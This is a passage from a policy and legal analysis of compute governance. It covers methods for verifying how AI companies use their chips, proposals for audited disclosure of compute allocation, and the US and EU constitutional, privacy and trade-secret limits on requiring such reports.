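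Checking a chip's location is much simpler. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several dozen servers around the world could narrow the location further, and Ansari cites research estimating that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location checks would suit the Chip Security Act, which is about diverted exports, but they don't reveal whether a chip is training a model.

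### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. The scale has four levels:

- **Currently deployable:** a working system or functional prototype exists.
- **Near-term:** engineers still have work to do, but they don't need fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
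- **Speculative:** nobody has a clear way to build it.

Eight mechanisms have at least one version that Ansari considers deployable now: cloud billing records, workload classification, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, cutting off cloud customers, export controls, and reporting rules based on compute thresholds. Most of these depend on a cloud company or on honest reporting. Of the eight, only physical inspection would get a monitor close to the workload of a developer that owns its cluster and doesn't want to cooperate.

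The ratings for the methods most relevant to workloads are below, beside Scher and Thiergart's estimates of feasibility and development time.

| Method | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | Whom the monitor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Deployable now for cloud records | High, under 1 year | Whoever keeps the log |
| Classification from power or traffic | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term otherwise | High, under 2 years, if inspectors first see the code | Whoever supervised the reference recording |
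| Slow links between groups of chips | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative if built into chips | High, under 1 year | Inspectors who check the wiring |
| Repeating declared work | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–5 years | The separate data center |
| Second processor beside the chip | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years | The designer and manufacturer |

These are individual judgements of a young field, and Ansari's came out before Kimpson's experiment and FlashProve. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic partly because they assume governments are strongly committed to making verification work. Even so, they say the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiable now or soon. That seems right for the amount, but it is true of the allocation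 only where the operator cooperates.

A domestic regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector. Ansari divides potential cheaters into companies trying to avoid costs, well-funded private groups, and hostile governments. To deter companies, a monitor only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Cloud records and classifiers might therefore be good enough for a US agency monitoring American developers, even if neither the United States nor China would rely on them to check the other.

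### Publishing how companies divide their compute

In November 2026, researchers proposed a system that would start with the most mature of these methods, the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute between research and customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

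1. The company logs every job, with the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. A research job also needs a record of its code and data. A job that runs a finished model needs the model's name and the number of tokens.
2. The company converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit. It then uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs improve its models' capabilities.
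3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
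| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

In a second example, a company that has deliberately slowed down spends 20% of its compute on capabilities and 51% on customers.

According to Lifland, an auditor would have to establish two things: that the compute it can see follows the published shares, and that the company isn't using compute it can't see. Existing laws could help more with the second. If a company declared 200,000 chips and BIS had evidence that it owned 300,000, the auditor would know that the published shares were incomplete.

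A register of large buildings wouldn't be enough. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers can spread training over many smaller sites, which weakens rules based on cluster size. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centers.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure.

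If a company could misreport 6% of its compute, the disclosure would still easily distinguish a company that spends 66% on capabilities from one that spends 20%. The disclosure would be much less reliable for detecting one large training run. At a site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 6% of the chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 44 days at 40% utilisation. Auditors could use the disclosure to check roughly how much of its compute a company spends on capabilities, but they would need a more precise method to enforce a ban on individual runs.

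### Objections to the disclosures

Much depends on how a company classifies its research. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presented an earlier version of the idea in August 2026. It says regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects will probably involve both.

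The August proposal tries to avoid the problem by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would have to share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the records, and whistleblower protections would let employees report cheating safely.

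Dean and Larsen instead count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research. This makes it harder to hide such work under another name, but it could also make a careful company look reckless. If a developer expanded its reliability research, its published capabilities share might rise even though it was trying to make its models safer.

The company writes the log, so it could also falsify it. The risks Dean and Larsen list include deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. They also worry that companies will try to improve the published number without changing what they do. They want companies to publish the shares where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and then, as soon as possible, in financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more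 carefully if they face real liability.

SB 53 is a weak starting point. It prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each spends that much in five hours. Companies would have much more reason to be truthful in financial reports, where false statements can lead to investor lawsuits and criminal charges.

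More thorough audits, like any extra measure to verify AI limits, could also expose valuable information. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Inspections also gave each side an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

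This is a more serious problem between governments than between a company and an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Companies already let financial auditors see sensitive records, but the proposed logs would also include customers' messages and the replies, unless the company had promised not to keep them. An auditor could probably verify most of the customer share from billing records and token counts without reading any conversations.

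Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They still support faster work on verification and more visibility into automated AI research. Publishing the shares wouldn't itself slow anyone down, so a government could require it before deciding whether to slow development.

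### What existing law could compel

No existing law clearly requires a company to prove what its chips are computing. Several laws could force it to provide some of the evidence, subject to constitutional and privacy limits on such demands.

| Evidence | Closest existing law | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs and chip-hours | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act; IEEPA for foreign customers | Needs a link to national defense, or a foreign interest under IEEPA |
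| Continuous readings of chip activity | Australia's reports from systems of national significance | Covers only designated critical facilities |
| Repeated samples of training | EU AI Act, which lets the Commission seek access to models and source code | No duty to save the copies or let anyone repeat the run |
| Location and attestation | Conditions on US export licenses; the Chip Security Act, if it passes | Doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States |
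| Shares of compute by use | SB 53 frameworks, if companies choose to include them | No duty to calculate or publish the shares |

Section 705 is the most promising provision for an American monitor. As long as the Act remains in force, BIS could require the owners of large clusters to keep job logs, report what shares of their computing go to research and to customers, and let officials inspect the records. BIS would have a plausible defense reason to ask, because in an emergency the government might want to know how much of the country's AI capacity it could redirect to military work, and that depends on what the chips are doing now.

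BIS would have much more trouble using section 705 to require new equipment. The power to inspect premises might let an official take a few current readings during a visit. BIS would find it very hard to justify using the same power to attach sensors to 40,000 chips and leave them there, or to make a developer send copies of an unfinished model to another data center. Congress would probably have to authorise either measure.

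If the European Commission doubted the compute figures that developers must document under the AI Act, it could ask for more information and seek access to the model. But its powers concern particular models, so it couldn't easily demand a breakdown of the other work run on the same cluster.

Contracts may provide hardware evidence before statutes do. NVIDIA could add the reporting-software condition it sets for foreign customers to its American sales contracts, and a company that wanted the chips would have little choice but to agree. The government would still need its own legal power to see the results.

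## Privacy, speech and trade secrets as limits

Even if a law clearly allowed an American agency to see what chips are computing, the agency would have to respect constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, the First protects speech and the right not to speak, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes. Lu applies the Fourth and First Amendments to cloud companies and concludes that the government can probably require reports of how much compute customers use but can't demand broad access to customers' encrypted data.

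### Records that a cloud company holds

The Fourth Amendment generally protects information that a person reasonably expects to stay private. Since the 1970s, courts have held that people usually lose that expectation when they give information to a business, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In 1979 the Supreme Court let police collect, without a warrant, the numbers a suspect dialed, because the telephone company recorded them for its own purposes. The content of the calls was still protected.

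By the same reasoning, Lu thinks a customer probably has no Fourth Amendment protection for its name, its usage logs or the amount of compute it bought. The customer's training data and models are content, more like the conversation itself.

The law does protect some business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had used 127 days of cell tower records to place a suspect's phone near four robberies. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search because they gave the government near-perfect surveillance of his movements. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the decision could undermine agencies' ordinary power to demand documents. The majority replied that a subpoena would still be enough in most investigations.

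In June 2026, after Lu's article appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had obtained Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. The court held that even a short period of location data was protected, and compared it to emails and documents stored on Google's servers. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) says the protection now depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it for the company's own use.

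A company's chip-hours are unlikely to pass this test because they reveal little about anyone's private life and the provider needs them to calculate the bill. Chatrie therefore doesn't change Lu's conclusion about usage totals, but it does strengthen the argument for protecting training data. Under Chatrie, an agency also can't avoid the warrant requirement by asking for only a small amount of protected data.

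It's less clear whether an agency could ask a cloud company to name every customer above a compute threshold. The company would have to search all its customers' records for matches, as Google did for the police. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* predicts litigation over whether *Chatrie* covers other "reverse" requests of this kind. A search of billing totals would be fairly easy to defend, but a search of customers' files for signs of AI training would not.

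### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a company that examines files for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu looks at cases about child sexual abuse images. Online companies must report these images if they find them, but don't have to look for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google's voluntary scanning didn't make it a government agent.

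Lu reads the cloud rule proposed in January 2024 as similar because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to scan for them. A duty to examine customers' training data would be much riskier. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers already do this, so they would struggle to claim they were doing it for their own purposes.

Two appeals courts have held that officials need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed, and two others have disagreed. If a classifier flagged a possible training run from its power use, officials might need a warrant to read the customer's code and confirm it.

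Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the government from translating a text it already has. The briefcase comparison fits better when a cloud customer uses its key to keep out even the company storing the data.

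The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that sell the public "computer storage or processing services" from giving the government records about a customer unless an exception applies. Those services probably include renting out AI chips. An agency can use a subpoena to get basic customer details, but these don't clearly include chip-hours.

A quarterly report on each large customer might therefore violate the Act unless the customer had consented. Regulators could tell providers to put consent in their contracts, though a court might doubt that such consent was voluntary. Congress could solve this by writing an exception. A provider's report on its own chips doesn't raise the problem, because it contains no information about customers.

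### Inspecting a server hall

Officials usually need a warrant to inspect a business against its owner's wishes, but they don't need evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. A judge can approve a routine inspection if the agency chose the site under a neutral plan.

A few closely regulated industries have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, the Supreme Court allowed inspections without a warrant on three conditions:

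1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. It needs to inspect without a warrant for the regulation to work.
3. The law gives owners fair notice and limits the time, place and scope of inspections.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but data centers have little history of close regulation. The second condition would also be hard to meet for a chip count, because nobody can empty a hall of 40,000 chips overnight, though it would be easier to meet for workloads, which can change in minutes.

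The facts of *Patel* also resemble a demand for a cloud company's customer list. Los Angeles police wanted to read hotels' guest registers on request. The court held that a hotel must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. An agency can meet this requirement by sending a subpoena that the company can challenge. Courts normally enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate, describes the records clearly and asks for relevant information.

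The law is less settled on regular reports about customers. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, but in 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb hand over details of its hosts and their rentals every month. A report on the few customers above a high compute threshold is closer to the bank rules, while a monthly list of every customer would look more like New York's law.

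### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company say something. Under the 1985 *Zauderer* decision, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report of how much compute a training run used would easily qualify.

Under the January 2024 proposal, cloud companies would also have to report whether a model could help with cyberattacks. A company might then have to give an opinion about a model it couldn't examine. Lu expects courts to review that duty more strictly.

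A 2024 case supports the distinction between facts and opinions. An appeals court found parts of California's AB 587 likely to violate the First Amendment, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had supported the challenge. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, a much more contested subject than a chip count.

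Courts are now considering AI disclosure requirements. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but wrote in the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. The judge applied a stricter test than *Zauderer*, asking whether the law was more extensive than necessary to serve a substantial state interest.

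xAI appealed, and Lawfare notes that the appeal may address how courts should evaluate such disclosure duties. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in July in favour of greater transparency. AB 2013 requires disclosure to the public, so a win for xAI would probably threaten a duty to publish compute shares more than a duty to report chip counts confidentially.

### From encryption code to model weights

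In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000, another appeals court agreed that programmers use source code to express ideas, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online.

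These cases don't protect everything a program does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still allowed a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

Model weights fit the encryption cases less well than source code does. Bernstein wrote his program for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a training process sets automatically, and nobody can read an argument in them. A developer could reply that its choices shape the model's output, or that researchers exchange weights to test scientific ideas. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. If courts treat weights as speech, they will probably still let the government regulate some of what a model can do.

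This uncertainty matters much more for licensing than for monitoring. A ban on publishing weights would resemble the rule that Bernstein challenged, but requiring a company to report that it trained a model wouldn't stop the company from publishing anything.

### Is compute monitoring an encryption backdoor?

Lu compares intrusive monitoring to the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software to get past an iPhone's security. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the question. A law that required cloud companies to read encrypted training data could make them write similar software for all their customers. Lu argues that this would force companies to express a view on privacy that contradicts their promises, and that such a broad measure would probably fail the strictest constitutional test.

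The comparison applies to only a small part of what a monitor might want to know. The four levels of monitoring are existence, hardware, users and workload, and the table divides workload into three questions.

| What the monitor asks | Does it need customer content? |
|---|---|
| Does a cluster exist, and where? | No |
| Which chips does it contain, and how many? | No |
| Who are its largest users? | No, though it needs customer records |
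| How much computation could a user have done? | No, chip-hours are enough |
| Is a job training or inference? | Usually not, if power or traffic readings are reliable |
| What data did the model learn from, and did it pass a safety test? | Usually yes |

Only the last question clearly raises the backdoor problem, and a monitor could often avoid it by asking the developer instead of the cloud company. Lu recognises the distinction and recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and transaction records. But a regulator that collects only this data may learn less about actual danger, since compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

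Lu's compelled-speech argument against a general backdoor is also weaker than the privacy argument, which rests on customers' right to keep their data private. Governments require functional software in many products, such as diagnostic systems in cars, and courts don't normally treat these requirements as forced political statements. A carmaker could say that almost any design choice expresses its values, just as a cloud company could say that its encryption expresses a commitment to privacy.

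### Trade secrets

US law can treat a trade secret as property, so the government may have to pay if it destroys the secret by publishing it. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company's claim depended largely on the law in force when it submitted the information. The claim was weak if the company knew the government might publish its data, and much stronger if it had been promised confidentiality.

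xAI also argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without payment. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but thought xAI had described its own too abstractly. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries. He contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

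The same approach would work for clusters. The total number of chips at a running site is rarely much of a secret, and companies often advertise it, but a diagram of how a developer connects its chips and divides a model among them could save a competitor months of work. Plans for a new cluster are also more sensitive than a report on an old one, because rivals could learn from them when the developer expects to release its next model. An agency can ask for any of this more safely if the law makes the answers confidential from the start.

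### Limits in Europe

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about living people. A director's home address, an engineer's login history and users' conversations with a chatbot are personal data, but a company's chip count isn't. Authorities need a legal basis to collect personal data, must limit it to what their purpose requires, and generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose.

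The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects private life, property and the freedom to run a business. Any limit on these rights must have a basis in law and be proportionate. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners, though the authorities kept their access. A confidential register of clusters would therefore be easier to defend than a public one that named the individuals behind each customer.

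In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an order for the messaging service Telegram to decrypt certain users' messages was disproportionate, because complying would have required a backdoor that weakened encryption for everyone. The court interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK.

Professional confidentiality adds protection for some content. A hospital might rent chips to train a model on patients' records, and a law firm might do the same with clients' files. An inspector could count the chips without exposing information that the doctor or lawyer has a duty to protect, but reading the data could expose it.

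EU trade secret law doesn't let a company refuse a disclosure that another law requires in the public interest, but officials must protect what they receive. The AI Act tells authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and to protect confidential business information, including source code. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

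### A register that thieves would want

Any central record of clusters could help the spies and saboteurs it is meant to guard against, by showing them which sites are most likely to hold valuable models and which buildings to attack. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department would probably have held such a record. Outsiders already know about most of the largest campuses, so a leak would reveal more about smaller sites, customers and future plans.

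A permanent access point would be more dangerous than a register of clusters, because an intruder who broke into it might be able to watch the computing itself instead of just stealing old information. Ball objects to monitoring features in chips partly because of this risk.

Bernabei and colleagues suggest limiting what chips record, but the items they would allow include a snapshot of a model's weights. That would be a serious risk, because anyone who stole a complete snapshot would have the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in a 16-bit format, small enough for a portable drive. A monitor that only needs to know whether a run passed a compute threshold shouldn't collect the weights.

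### Asking for less

An agency could avoid many of these problems by collecting totals. It could ask each company how many chips of each type it has at each site, and how many chip-hours each large customer used, without asking for code or data. Lu suggests that technology on the chips could eventually report how much compute a customer used, and where, without revealing anything else.

Independent auditors could check more sensitive records and give the government only their conclusions. Ball thinks companies would trust a neutral private body more than a regulator, because they fear another agency might obtain the information and use it against them. But if a law requires the audit, a court might treat the auditor as the government's agent, so the law would still need to limit what the auditor could examine.

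The law could also forbid agencies to reuse the reports for unrelated purposes such as tax or immigration enforcement. It should allow some exceptions, since the register would have little value if officials couldn't use it to investigate a dangerous training run. Requiring a warrant would be a sensible way to control access to customers' code, data or conversations. The agency would have to tell a judge what it suspected and which records it needed.

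### A chip count and a set of training logs

Suppose BIS issued two orders under the Defense Production Act while that Act was in force. The first would require anyone with a cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format to report the cluster's address and the number and type of its chips every quarter. The second would require the same companies to hand over the training logs from every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including the code, settings, datasets and test results. Both orders would promise confidentiality.

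| Issue | Chip counts | Training logs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A few facts from the company's own records | Large amounts of material, possibly including customers' protected data |
| Speech | Plain facts | Mostly facts, but a demand for decryption tools would raise Lu's objection |
| Trade secrets | Low value for most existing sites | Could show a competitor how to build the model |
| Link to national defense | Measures industrial capacity | Harder to justify for every run |

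The chip count would very likely survive a constitutional challenge because it is narrow, factual and easy to answer, and does not require anyone to open a customer's files. The remaining legal risk would be the dispute over whether section 705 allows the government to require reports indefinitely.

The order for training logs would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A cloud company might be unable to comply without breaking its customers' encryption. A developer with its own cluster couldn't make that argument, because the logs are its own business records. But it could argue that BIS had no good reason to demand the details of every large run. A court would probably narrow the order or refuse to enforce it.

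BIS would have a better chance with a subpoena to one developer about one training run. It could use the chip count to show why it needed the logs. If a developer reported 40,000 Rubin chips but could account for only half of their chip-hours over 90 days, the missing hours would be enough for a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. BIS could then request the logs for those hours, and the developer could ask a judge to review the request before complying.
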